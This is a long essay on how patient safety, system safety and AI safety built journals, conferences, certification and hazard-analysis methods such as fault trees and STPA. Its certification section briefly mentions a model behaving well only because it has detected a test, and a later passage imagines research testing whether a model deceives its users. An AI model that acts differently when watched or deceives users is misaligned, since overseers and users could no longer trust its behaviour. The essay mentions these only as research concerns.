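In *The "To Err is Human" report and the patient safety literature* (2006), Stelfox and colleagues measured how publishing and funding changed after the report. They searched MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, for English-language articles on patient safety and medical errors published between November 1994 and November 2004, and found 5,514. They analysed these with an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a measurement before and after a known event. For research awards, they used US federal data for fiscal years 1995 to 2004.

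| Measure | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles per 100,000 in MEDLINE | 59 | 164 |
| Original safety research per 100,000 in MEDLINE | 24 | 41 |
| Safety awards per 100,000 federal biomedical research awards | 5 | 141 |
| Share of safety articles about malpractice | 6% | 2% |
| Share of safety articles about organisational culture | 1% | 5% |

The most common subject changed from malpractice before the report to organisational culture after it. This fits the report's argument that faulty systems cause more harm than careless individuals, although neither subject ever made up more than a small share of the articles.

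Only 17 of the 105 additional articles per 100,000 reported original research. AHRQ's large grants began in 2001, and many of their results would have appeared after the search ended. The delay may also explain why culture became the leading subject before many people had researched it. A review of AHRQ's first projects found that the effects of culture were among the least studied questions.

An interrupted time series cannot separate the report's effect from the effects of other events at about the same time. Congress raised AHRQ's safety budget soon afterwards, partly because of the report, and the British government published its own estimate of harm. Some authors may also have begun to use the word "safety" for work they would previously have called quality improvement or risk management. MEDLINE had no subject heading for patient safety until about 2012, according to Smith and Valenta,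 so the count depended on the search terms Stelfox and colleagues chose. A comparison with a similar medical topic that had no famous report would have strengthened the case.

*First, Do No Harm (Gone Wrong)*, a later and larger count of 12,415 publications on medical errors, found the same timing, with the number of papers growing slowly until 1999 and exponentially from 2000 to 2010. The earlier result is therefore unlikely to have been a quirk of the search, but the same events could explain both. Stelfox and colleagues concluded that the report "appears to have stimulated" research. Their counts of papers and grants could not show whether patients would be any safer, and they said this remained unknown.

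### Where AI safety results appear

AI safety researchers usually post their papers as preprints, without waiting for peer review. Many then submit them to a machine-learning conference. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026), working with Serena Oduro, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 (about 35 papers) to 6.4% in 2025 (nearly 1,300). About 97% of the safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, and the rest at conferences on AI ethics.

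Reviewers at these conferences expect experiments with measurable results. In Silva's count, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, which are scores a computer calculates from a model's outputs, and only about 1% studied people. Such scores are cheap to produce and easy to compare, but researchers can learn little from them about how a hospital or a bank would use a model, or whether staff there would notice when the model failed.

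Conferences are too slow for many researchers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says that even the fastest take about three months, by which time newer models are out. The founders of the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion that opened in 2018, explained that two decades earlier they might have built a journal or a conference, but that an online forum could offer "much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review" (quoted in Pablo, 2022, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki).

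The Alignment Forum and its larger parent site, LessWrong, host quick and detailed criticism, but only on some posts. To join the forum, authors must win the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. Professional work on alignment is not enough by itself. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once asked researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual conferences. Some said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, and others that they didn't know how to write such papers or were too busy. The first answer is worrying because a researcher's colleagues are likely to share the same blind spots.

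AI companies also publish a great deal, including long reports on the safety tests of new models. Company staff usually run the tests and decide what to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed research papers before release, mostly for how they would look, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. The account is anonymous and covers one company, but any employer that sells the product under study has a similar incentive. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the research the article criticises.

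### New venues and their rules

Two journals relevant to AI safety have started since mid-2025. On 24 June 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, announced an open-access journal on AI security and privacy (Çıtak, 2025, *ACM launches journal on AI security and privacy*). The journal covers protecting AI systems from attack and using AI to defend other systems, so it suits only part of AI safety research.

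The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the largest AI conferences, held a special track on alignment at its 2025 meeting and another in Singapore in January 2026. AAAI (2025) asked reviewers to judge whether a paper addressed a central problem in making AI safe, showed knowledge of earlier work, offered a new method or perspective, and tested it well enough. The topics ranged from interpretability to governance and public participation. Full papers for the 2026 track were due by 1 August 2025, and authors received the final decision on 8 November, 14 weeks later.

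The more ambitious of the two new journals is the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected papers in the summer of 2026 and planned to open to everyone in October. Philanthropic funds paid for its first year. Its senior editors include researchers at non-profits and academics at MIT, Stanford and University College London. Its advisers include Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center. The field is so small that a few people can set the standards in several places. For example, one of the journal's editors, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also helped chair the alignment track in Singapore.

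The editors accept papers for their correctness, insight and value to other alignment researchers. A paper should make a claim whose importance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. The journal expects to reject most new benchmarks, tests of models that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, and interpretability studies that only report findings from one model. It welcomes negative results, including refutations of published work and failed attempts to put an idea into mathematics. For now, it is unlikely to review work on governance, social effects or how people interact with AI.

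The Alignment Journal also plans to pay its reviewers, which academic journals rarely do. Under one proposed scale, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, or double that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would earn $600. For $300 more, a reviewer could write a public summary of the paper's strengths and weaknesses to help readers decide whether to read it. Authors would not have to agree with the summary, but they could withdraw the paper if they found it unacceptable.

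The organisers tried a cheaper version on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at a cost of about $850 a paper. The initial reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers took longer to answer the authors' replies. Since the conference also had deadlines, the organisers could not tell how much the money had helped. The plan has another weakness in a field that depends on government testers, because staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US national laboratories mostly cannot accept the fees. The journal would let them give the money to charity instead, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

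### Ahmed's study and the replies to it

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) give the best-known academic account of this culture in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the distant future and human extinction have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads its favourite books, takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums. Such a student could absorb the community's moral beliefs and research questions before meeting a critic of either.

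Ahmed's team published in *First Monday*, an online journal about the internet, in a special issue on the power of the AI industry. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what authors can say in computer science publications. Ahmed's study describes one community in detail and deliberately excludes others, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields, such as early system safety, whose engineers also shared employers, a society and a newsletter.

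A reader posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, but the discussion there had little substance. One commenter complained that the text was hard to read and did not state its main point. Researchers who looked at the field's papers and co-authors gave more substantial replies.

Co-authorship is one way to test whether the community is closed. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), mapped who wrote papers with whom at 12 conferences and found a divide between safety researchers and ethics researchers. They left out preprints, where much AI safety work appears, so the divide across all research could be wider or narrower.

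Silva builds on Ahmed to argue that the field's definition of safety excludes harm to Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none makes it a central concern. This is partly a result of the method. The language models had to put each paper into a single category, and the definition of ethics included discrimination while that of safety did not, so a paper mainly about racial bias would almost always count as ethics. However, many safety organisations use similar definitions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the simple idea that AI safety covers any research meant to reduce harm from AI, and find that it conflicts with how researchers in the field often talk. Editors of safety journals have to decide what counts as safety whenever they choose which papers to accept.

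Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, focuses more on how well researchers support their claims, and proposes a code of eight principles for evidence. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, and by his own figures the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%. The measure also puts new papers at a disadvantage, because they can hardly cite replications that nobody has had time to do. A fairer test would look for replications in the two or three years after publication.

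### What a useful finding would earn

Suppose a researcher takes a published test of whether a model deceives its users, runs it on a newer model and gets a different result. The researcher could post the finding on LessWrong the same day and get good criticism by the evening, but few universities would count the post towards a job. Reviewers for the alignment track in Singapore would look for a new method or perspective. The Alignment Journal might accept the finding as a refutation if the original paper had made a general claim, but would probably reject it otherwise. If the researcher worked for the model's developer, the company could put the result in its next safety report or leave it out.

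The Grumman engineer who spotted the F-14's fuel vent didn't need a journal, because the finding went straight to the Navy. But an engineer at another company would have learned of it only by chance. A nurse with a comparable result from one ward could write it up under the SQUIRE guidelines and send it to a journal for such papers.

AI safety's new venues favour theory and new methods, and the field already has plenty of places for quick discussion. It has a greater need for a venue that publishes replications, accounts of safeguards that failed in use, and incident analyses, all reviewed carefully enough for universities and regulators to trust. AHRQ's case site is a good model and would be cheap to copy. An editor could ask outside specialists to comment on the more instructive incidents among those that large developers must now report to California. A well-known model is much harder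 to disguise than a hospital, though, and the developers would have to agree to release the details.

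## Professional societies and certification

Certification judges a person, rather than a piece of work as peer review does. A recognised body confirms that somebody is competent to practise, usually after an examination and some years of experience. A hospital or missile contractor hiring a safety specialist rarely has time to read the candidate's publications and may employ nobody who could assess them, so a certificate can help even if it is only a rough guide.

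Societies, certification boards and licensing authorities all set standards, but they have very different powers over people who ignore them.

| Institution | Main purpose | What it can do to someone who falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Learned society | Advance a subject through meetings and publications | Turn down a paper or end a membership |
| Professional association | Represent practitioners, often under a code of ethics | Expel a member, who can carry on working |
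| Voluntary certification board | Examine practitioners | Withdraw a certificate that employers may not have asked for |
| Licensing authority | Decide who may legally practise or use a title | Take away the licence and act against anyone who works without one |

Many societies are both learned societies and professional associations. *History of the Board*, by California's licensing board for engineers, land surveyors and geologists (BPELSG), shows that licences also vary in strength. Under a "practice act", such as the one for mechanical engineering, people need a licence to do the work unless the law exempts them. A "title act" protects only the title, so anyone may do the work but only registered people may use the title.

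### A society for contractors and their customers

The founders of the System Safety Society complained that existing bodies were unreceptive to their long-range plans, but its history does not name those bodies. The society, now the International System Safety Society, says in its description of the method that engineers and safety specialists had long tried to avoid hazards, but that until recently few had organised that work across the whole life of a product. A likely explanation for the complaint, though not a documented one, is that this approach did not fit the existing bodies. The older safety organisations dealt mainly with injuries to workers, and many engineering societies served a single branch, such as mechanical engineering. An engineer who wanted to discuss how a missile's exhaust might reach a fuel vent would have been an outsider in both.

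The society started in Los Angeles, around USC, and its first four presidents all belonged to the Southern California chapter. O'Reilly's textbook appendix, *Professional System Safety and Related Societies and Organizations*, dates the founding to 1962 rather than December 1963, perhaps counting from the group's first meetings. The society was originally called the Aerospace System Safety Society, but members voted to drop "Aerospace" in 1967. Companies could join from 1972.

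The society incorporated in Washington, DC, in October 1973, and the three people who signed the papers all gave addresses in the Virginia suburbs. The society took the American tax status for business leagues and professional associations, whereas the National Patient Safety Foundation was a charity.

The International System Safety Society lists 31 presidents who served between 1963 and 2015. Seven worked for the armed services or federal agencies, and most of the others worked for companies and consultancies. The society's leaders therefore came from both the government, which bought safety work, and the contractors that sold it. This made the society a good place to compare methods, but it also made it hard for the society to impose qualifications that either side disliked.

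### MIL-STD-1574 and the registered safety engineer

The Air Force tried to impose certification requirements on contractors' engineers through MIL-STD-1574, its system safety standard for space and missile programmes. The industry safety staff whom Banas interviewed in 1977 called these requirements unfair, unjust and a "restrictive precedent".

Contractors had reason to object to the Air Force rule. American licensing laws commonly exempt engineers who work on their employer's own products, so an aerospace company could design a missile without employing many licensed engineers. The rule took away some of the company's freedom to decide who was qualified. The same contractors expected lawsuits over hazards that their engineers had found but that nobody had budgeted to fix. An engineer who could lose a certificate might have been less willing to leave such a hazard alone, which would have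 been awkward for the company but safer for the pilot.

The Air Force reissued its standard in August 1979, according to EverySpec's catalogue entry, *MIL-STD-1574A, Military Standard* (1979), and in January 1993 the Department of Defense replaced it with a new version of MIL-STD-882. The new version required every contractor to put one person in charge of system safety on each programme, and the government buyer could set minimum qualifications for that person. For a complex programme, a guide in the appendix recommended a degree in engineering or science and four years' experience in system safety or a related discipline. Certification was only "desired". For a simple programme, the guide accepted a high school diploma, training in system safety and four years' experience.

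The Air Force Safety Agency was firmer in its July 2000 handbook, calling certification "required" on complex programmes. But the handbook was also a guide, so qualifications were binding only if the programme manager wrote them into the contract. One of the credentials it named was registration as a professional engineer in safety, but by then almost nowhere offered that registration to new applicants.

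That registration was a Californian title. In 1968 the state let its licensing board recognise new branches of engineering, and practitioners could petition for them. According to the California Society of Professional Engineers' *PE Licensing in CA and Other States* (2001), the board accepted nine branches during the 1970s, including safety, and refused five, including plumbing and welding. It also approved aerospace engineering, but that branch received no funding. Banas, who wrote his thesis in Monterey, listed himself as a professional engineer in system safety from 1977, and almost certainly held the new title.

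It was a title act, so unregistered engineers could still analyse hazards. In the 1980s the legislature removed the board's power to create titles, at the board's request. In June 1998 the governor signed a bill to end the safety, quality and corrosion titles. A board official had explained that no other state recognised them, according to Cal-OSHA's *Adieu to Registered Safety Engineer Title*. The California Code's *Business and Professions Code Section 6732.4* (2018) bars the board from examining safety engineers on or after 1 January 1999, although people who already held the title could keep it. The Air Force handbook appeared 18 months after that date, but its first edition dates from 1991, so the reference to registration may have survived from when the examination was still open.

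That left voluntary certification. The Board of Certified Safety Professionals (BCSP) examines safety practitioners from all industries and awards the title of Certified Safety Professional. The System Safety Society has sponsored the board since 1977 and nominates directors, according to the society's *Board of Certified Safety Professionals*. BCSP later introduced a system safety examination for holders of its main certificate. It had 100 multiple-choice questions and a three-hour limit, according to Sutcliffe's *CSP Construction Safety Exams Available*. The board no longer lists that specialty among its credentials. Few employers seem to have needed it, and candidates first had to qualify in general safety, much of which has little relevance to missile work.

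### Patient safety's foundations and its certificate

Patient safety organisations began in a single medical specialty, anaesthesia. In 1985 Ellison Pierce, a past president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, and several colleagues founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation. Anaesthetists were paying very high premiums for malpractice insurance, and a television documentary had frightened the public about deaths under anaesthesia. The foundation brought together doctors, nurses, insurers and makers of anaesthetic machines. It published a newsletter and gave small research grants.

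Organisations close to the foundation had some authority over anaesthetists, though the foundation itself had none. In 1986 the anaesthesiologists' society adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery, based on rules that Harvard's teaching hospitals had written. The society could not force members to follow them, but a doctor who ignored them would have found it harder to defend a lawsuit, and some insurers charged less to doctors who monitored patients more safely. A voluntary standard can therefore strongly influence practice if courts and insurers use it.

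In 1997, two years before *To Err Is Human*, the American Medical Association helped to launch the National Patient Safety Foundation, which it modelled on the anaesthesia foundation. The new foundation covered all of health care. It held an annual congress, funded research and in 2011 started a membership society for individuals. It also set up a certification board, which in 2012 began examining candidates for the title of Certified Professional in Patient Safety.

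A candidate for the certificate needs either a bachelor's degree and three years' experience in health care, or an associate degree (usually two years of study) and five years' experience. Clinical training counts as experience. No specialist degree is required, which suits a field whose practitioners mostly belong to other professions. Holders renew every three years by taking another examination or completing 45 hours of continuing education. Several thousand people have earned the certificate, very roughly one for each of the about 6,000 hospitals in the United States.

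In May 2017 the National Patient Safety Foundation merged into the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a Boston non-profit that Donald Berwick had helped to found, and the institute took over the certificate. The two organisations already had people in common, including Berwick, who had co-chaired the panel behind the foundation's *Free from Harm* (2015), which the institute endorsed. The merger made sense for two charities with similar aims, but it also made the general American body for patient safety part of an organisation for improving quality, much as AHRQ had placed safety research within quality research. The anaesthesia foundation stayed independent and is still active.

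### AI safety's association and credentials

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the closest thing AI safety has to a society of its own. Its most prominent leader is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The association held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, at the headquarters of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and its second in February 2026, at UNESCO's headquarters. It promotes research, publishes policy recommendations and tries to bring together safety researchers and ethics researchers, who rarely write papers with each other. It does not examine or license anyone. In the table's terms, it is a learned society that also campaigns.

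Like the founders of the System Safety Society, its organisers could have worked within an existing society. The Association for Computing Machinery and AAAI are far larger, and both publish safety research. A separate association can speak more freely about what governments should do, but it starts with less money and less influence over university appointments.

Accreditation for auditors is further along, although it covers a narrow kind of audit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems. A company can hire a certification firm to check whether it follows the standard, and a national accreditation body can check that the firm is competent and independent. Since July 2025, a second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what these firms must do. Anthropic obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001 in January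 2025. Certification confirms that a company has policies, assigns responsibilities and reviews risks, but not that a particular model is safe.

No comparable system accredits the small organisations that test frontier models for dangerous abilities or deception. In September 2025 the British government published a plan for the AI assurance industry, meaning firms that check other organisations' AI systems. The government planned to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills an auditor needs, with professional certification or registration as a long-term aim. That order is sensible because it is hard to write an examination before people agree on what the job involves. An American non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched in January 2026 to develop standards for outside audits of frontier developers, including graded levels of assurance.

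People can already earn certificates in AI governance and auditing. The International Association of Privacy Professionals has offered an AI governance exam since 2024 and requires no experience. ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, introduced an AI audit credential in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised auditing qualification. Like BCSP's system safety examination, it supplements a broader credential. These certificates suit people who apply laws and company policies. An employer can learn little from them about whether someone can recognise when a model is behaving well only because it has detected a test.

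### The argument over certification

The most obvious benefit of certification is trust. Regulators in California and Brussels will receive risk assessments from people they have never met, and they could learn something about those people from a common qualification. Smith and Valenta go further for patient safety, arguing that hospitals have made slow progress because the people who lead safety work are usually promoted into the job without formal training in it. They want the field to agree on core skills and require certification. As evidence, they cite research on 302 investigations of harm to patients, many of which proposed remedies unlikely to prevent a repeat.

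That research shows that many investigations were weak, but not that certified investigators would have done better. It would be fairly easy to compare certified and uncertified staff. The certificate also doesn't seem to have mattered much to the field's leaders. Of the 26 members of the *Free from Harm* panel, which met about three years after the first examination, only two have the certificate after their names, and one of those ran the foundation that awarded it. A third has what is probably a misprint of it. The others had earned their reputations through research, clinical work, management or patient advocacy.

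BCSP warns that its certification "is not a guarantee or assurance" of anyone's competence. This is legal language, but it is also accurate, because a multiple-choice exam can show that a candidate knows what a fault tree is but not that the candidate would have noticed the F-14's fuel vent.

Supporters of certification also hope it will give people the power to refuse unsafe work. A licence can do this if the law requires a licensed person's approval, because an employer who dismisses an engineer for refusing to sign must find another who will risk a career by signing. A voluntary certificate doesn't give people this power, and neither did California's safety title, since a company could assign the same analysis to someone unregistered.

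An early case from automated transport shows how little a professional society can do by itself. In 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit system in California dismissed three engineers who had raised concerns about its automatic train control. That October, soon after the system opened, a fault in the controls sent a train off the end of the track at Fremont. The California Society of Professional Engineers investigated the dismissals, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told the court hearing their lawsuit that an engineer's contract should include an implied duty to protect the public. The societies gave the engineers support and publicity only after they had been dismissed, and the three settled before trial without getting their jobs back.

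A licence gives its holder some standing against an employer, but it also makes the holder a convenient person for the state to blame. In 2021 Tennessee's nursing board revoked the licence of RaDonda Vaught, a nurse who had given a patient a fatal dose of the wrong drug, and the next year a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. She had reported the mistake herself. Patient safety organisations objected that punishing her would make other nurses less willing to report errors, and that the hospital's own systems had contributed to the mistake.

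AI safety staff could get much of the protection of a licence without having one. California's frontier AI law already forbids large developers from retaliating against employees working on serious risks who report a catastrophic danger. Such a law helps researchers speak up, but does not let them veto a model's release.

Critics worry that certification would freeze methods before they mature. BCSP admits that its examinations may not always reflect "the most current state of the art", even though methods in its field change more slowly than those for testing AI. An AI safety examination written in 2023 would have concentrated on getting chatbots to say forbidden things. By 2026, someone who passed it might be testing agents that work unsupervised for a day. The history of the older fields doesn't show how serious this risk is, because neither made certification compulsory for long enough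 to freeze its methods. It does show that examinations can be discontinued when too few people need them.

The risk of shutting out newcomers is easier to estimate. If AI safety had applied the Department of Defense's suggested minimum for complex programmes (a degree and four years' experience) in 2025, anyone qualifying through AI safety work alone would have had to be in the field by 2021. Available estimates suggest the field nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so probably no more than a third of its members could have qualified that way. Counting experience in related disciplines would have let in others, such as security engineers, but hardly any recent graduates of the fellowships. Patient safety's certificate is less restrictive because nurses can count their years on a ward.

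Certification makes the most sense for outside auditors, incident investigators and the government staff who review AI developers' safety reports. The people who rely on them often can't judge their work, and a bad audit may do more damage than no audit. Researchers are the wrong people to certify, because their colleagues can read and criticise their work, and many useful ideas have come from people with unusual backgrounds. A first certificate could require candidates to find faults planted in a real test report, and could expire after two years so that holders had to keep their knowledge current. Developers should not write the examination alone. Regulators could begin by preferring certified auditors, and make the certificate compulsory only if those auditors turned out to find more faults than others.

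## Whose methods became the field's methods

A certificate can only test people on methods their field already has. Those methods usually come from the profession that supplied most of the field's first members. Critics of system safety and patient safety claim that a field studies what its dominant profession knows how to study and neglects causes of harm that require other skills.

This could happen without bad faith. Researchers propose projects they can finish, reviewers approve methods they recognise, and heads of department hire people whose work they can judge. In their 1981 handbook for nuclear regulators, Vesely and colleagues caricatured the result in "Professor Jones", a senior, well-funded expert in one part of a problem. He follows the fascinating questions his work raises, and each one takes him further from what the decision-makers need to know. When the decision is due, they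 lack essential information that the same effort could have produced.

The claim would gain support if a dominant profession overlooked a serious cause of harm until people from another discipline began studying it. Cases where a profession knew how to study something but chose not to, or where outsiders' methods spread while the profession stayed in charge, would count against it.

### Fault trees, from missiles to power stations

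Many early system safety engineers worked for companies that built electrical and mechanical equipment, where people were used to estimating how often a part would break. H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Laboratories built on that skill when they developed fault tree analysis while working on Minuteman. Ericson dates the work to about 1961, and a Boeing guide gives 1962. Boeing wrote computer programs to simulate and draw the trees, and began using the method on commercial aircraft around 1966. The nuclear industry adopted it in the 1970s, the chemical industry in the 1980s and robotics in the 1990s.

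An analyst starts with one unwanted event and asks what would be immediately necessary and sufficient to cause it, then asks the same about each cause, down to parts with known failure rates. Symbols called gates show whether any one of the causes is enough (an OR gate) or all of them must occur (an AND gate).

Suppose the unwanted event is that a control room loses all power in a given month. This happens only if the mains supply fails AND the backup fails. The backup fails if the generator does not start OR the switch that connects it sticks. Suppose the mains supply has a 1% chance of failing each month and, when the backup is needed, the generator fails 2% of the time and the switch 1% of the time.

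Assume also that the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. The OR gate then gives:

P(backup fails) = 0.02 + 0.01 − (0.02 × 0.01) = 0.0298

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both parts fail. The AND gate multiplies:

P(no power) = 0.01 × 0.0298 = 0.000298

That is one blackout in about 280 years. The tree is useful even without the numbers, because it lists the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause a blackout. Here, a blackout requires the mains to fail along with either the generator or the switch, so no single failure can black out the room.

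Now suppose that the mains connection and the generator share a basement, which has a 0.1% chance of flooding each month, and that a flood would disable both. If the earlier figures still hold for every other cause, the result is:

P(no power) = 0.001 + (0.999 × 0.000298) ≈ 0.0013

Blackouts are now more than four times as likely, at about one every 64 years, and a single event, which engineers call a common cause, can produce one. An analyst who left it out would also give bad advice, because they would expect a second generator in the same basement to make blackouts almost three times rarer, when it would prevent only about 15% of them.

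An analyst who thinks of the flood can add it to the fault tree, and Ericson lists finding common causes as one of the method's uses. But analysts have to decide where to look. Vesely and colleagues advised anyone who wanted a probability to take the tree down to "component failures for which data are obtainable". This is practical advice, because the probability can't be calculated without data. It also directs attention towards valves and switches, which have failure records, and away from causes without such records, such as a manager's decision to postpone maintenance.

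The military standard MIL-STD-882 sets contractors tasks such as identifying hazards but does not prescribe techniques, as Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who became a safety engineer at MIT, points out in *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees* (2024). The engineers' own training therefore probably did more than the standard to make fault trees popular. Leveson also notes that the 1969 and 1977 editions covered only hardware, and that special tasks for software were added in 1984.

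NASA's experience fits the claim less well. Early in the Apollo programme, the estimated chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them home was unacceptably low. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), this discouraged the agency from such calculations until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Until then it relied on qualitative methods, such as asking what would happen if each part failed. NASA's engineers knew how to do the calculation, but the agency gave it up because the result was unwelcome. The organisation that commissions safety work can therefore influence the choice of method as much as the profession that does it.

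### Leveson's accidents without failures

Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that the traditional methods rest on the outdated assumption that accidents begin when something fails. Software does not wear out. When it causes an accident, it has usually done what its developers intended, but they misunderstood what the rest of the system needed. Many operators now supervise automatic controls instead of working the equipment directly, and they make mistakes when they misread what the automation is doing.

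Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a short stop to replace the catalyst, and were warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. Everybody believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, because earlier tests had shown this. The catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests.

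The two did react and produced gas. When the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded, although every protective device had worked as designed until then.

The operators had added heat because they thought the reactor was starting too slowly. An investigator who stopped at "operator error" would have missed that Shell had not trained them for a start-up, that the automatic controls gave them almost no help outside normal running, and that they had no indication of how fast the temperature was rising.

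Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a computer, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. It chooses commands based on its estimate of the process's current state. Accidents happen when that estimate is wrong, when feedback is late or missing, or when the controller follows unsuitable rules. A manager supervising a plant and a regulator supervising a company are controllers too, so one diagram can include every level from a valve to a government.

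Her hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), applies the model to a design before anything goes wrong. It has four steps, which would look roughly like this at Moerdijk:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The loss is death or injury, and one hazard is excessive pressure in the reactor.
2. Draw the control structure, with every controller, command and source of feedback.
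3. Look for unsafe commands. A command can be dangerous if a controller gives it, omits it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or too late. Adding heat is unsafe when the temperature is already climbing fast, and closing the outlet is unsafe when gas is building up.
4. Work out why a controller might do this. Operators might add heat because their display omits the rate of temperature rise.

The remedy for that last scenario is a better display or an automatic cut-off, which engineers would not find by trying to make the valves more reliable. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) describes flawed requirements as the kind of cause that fault trees miss and STPA is designed to catch. Engineers can also start STPA while the design is still a rough concept and easy to change.

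Leveson analysed Moerdijk after the explosion, when everybody knew about the reaction. A team working before it, and sharing the designers' belief that the catalyst was harmless, might also have missed the reaction, though it would have had a good chance of noticing the inadequate display.

A blind comparison at a fertiliser plant is better evidence. Before the plant opened, experts did a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through a design asking what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from its intended value. They recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply when a unit tripped, and this omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. Researchers then gave the same system to an STPA team that knew nothing of the fire and had only information from before the plant opened. The STPA team found the problem with less than half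 the people and less than half the time.

The result is striking, but it comes from one plant. Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, co-authored the study. The STPA team could also question people about the system, and anyone who knew of the fire might have revealed something about it. Leveson herself says scientific comparisons in this industry are only beginning.

### The case for keeping the numbers

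Some defenders of fault trees think Leveson's criticism applies to narrow versions of the method. Ericson's course separates a failure, in which a part breaks, from a fault, which is any unwanted state. One of his categories, the command fault, covers a part that works correctly but at the wrong time because it received a command, as the outlet at Moerdijk did.

Probabilistic risk assessment, which uses fault trees to estimate how likely accidents are, can handle failures that depend on each other. Ericson gives the formula for dependent events, which multiplies the chance of one by the chance of the other once the first has happened. AVIATE (2024), a research centre at the University of Illinois, therefore overstates the method's limits when it says in its slides that failures must be independent. In the control room with the flooding basement, the backup fails in about 12% of mains failures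 instead of 3%. Evidence for the 12% is hard to find because floods are rare and most basements have no record of one.

The analyst's skill also matters. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a 2014 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, a critic who appears to be Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University recalled that his group's fault tree of a textbook pressure vessel was more complete than Leveson's or the 1981 handbook's. He added that another researcher, Daniel Jackson, had found problems that STPA missed in an example from Leveson's own book. If every new team finds something, some of STPA's apparent advantage may come from having a second team look.

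Leveson and the probabilistic analysts disagree most about prediction. A plant owner who can afford a flood barrier or a second generator, but not both, needs to know which would prevent more blackouts, and STPA does not give a probability for either. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA*, Leveson replies that past data are a poor guide, because people build new systems when the old ones no longer suit them, and because systems drift towards higher risk as their use changes. She considers it essentially impossible to estimate the effect of future changes.

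Her reply is convincing for new software, which has no history, but much less so for pumps and switches, which have run in large numbers for decades. A rough estimate is enough when one option is several times better than the other, as the barrier is in this example. Engineers can sensibly use STPA to find hazards, then fault trees to rank those they have data for.

System safety therefore supports the claim fairly well. Engineers who knew hardware focused on hardware failures, and a computer scientist did the most to develop an alternative, STPA. It is now widely used in aviation, defence and car-making, but chemical plants still mostly rely on HAZOP, the method their engineers know.

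### Wears and Sutcliffe on who led patient safety

The same claim about medicine comes from an emergency physician and an organisational theorist. Wears and Sutcliffe (2019), in *Still Not Safe*, set out to explain why patient safety became famous around 2000 and then achieved so little. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. During the twentieth century, control of medical work moved from individual doctors to managers, who believed in finding one best way to do each task. Some clinicians became managers themselves, which kept control within the health professions.
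2. In the 1990s the leaders of the new movement began to describe harm to patients as "error".
3. Managers can count errors and write standard procedures to prevent them, so this description suited the way they already worked.
4. After *To Err Is Human*, politicians and the public wanted quick results. Hospitals launched programmes that clinicians and managers could run, and these crowded out psychologists, engineers and other safety scientists.
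5. Without those people's skills, the field produced a great deal of activity and little improvement.

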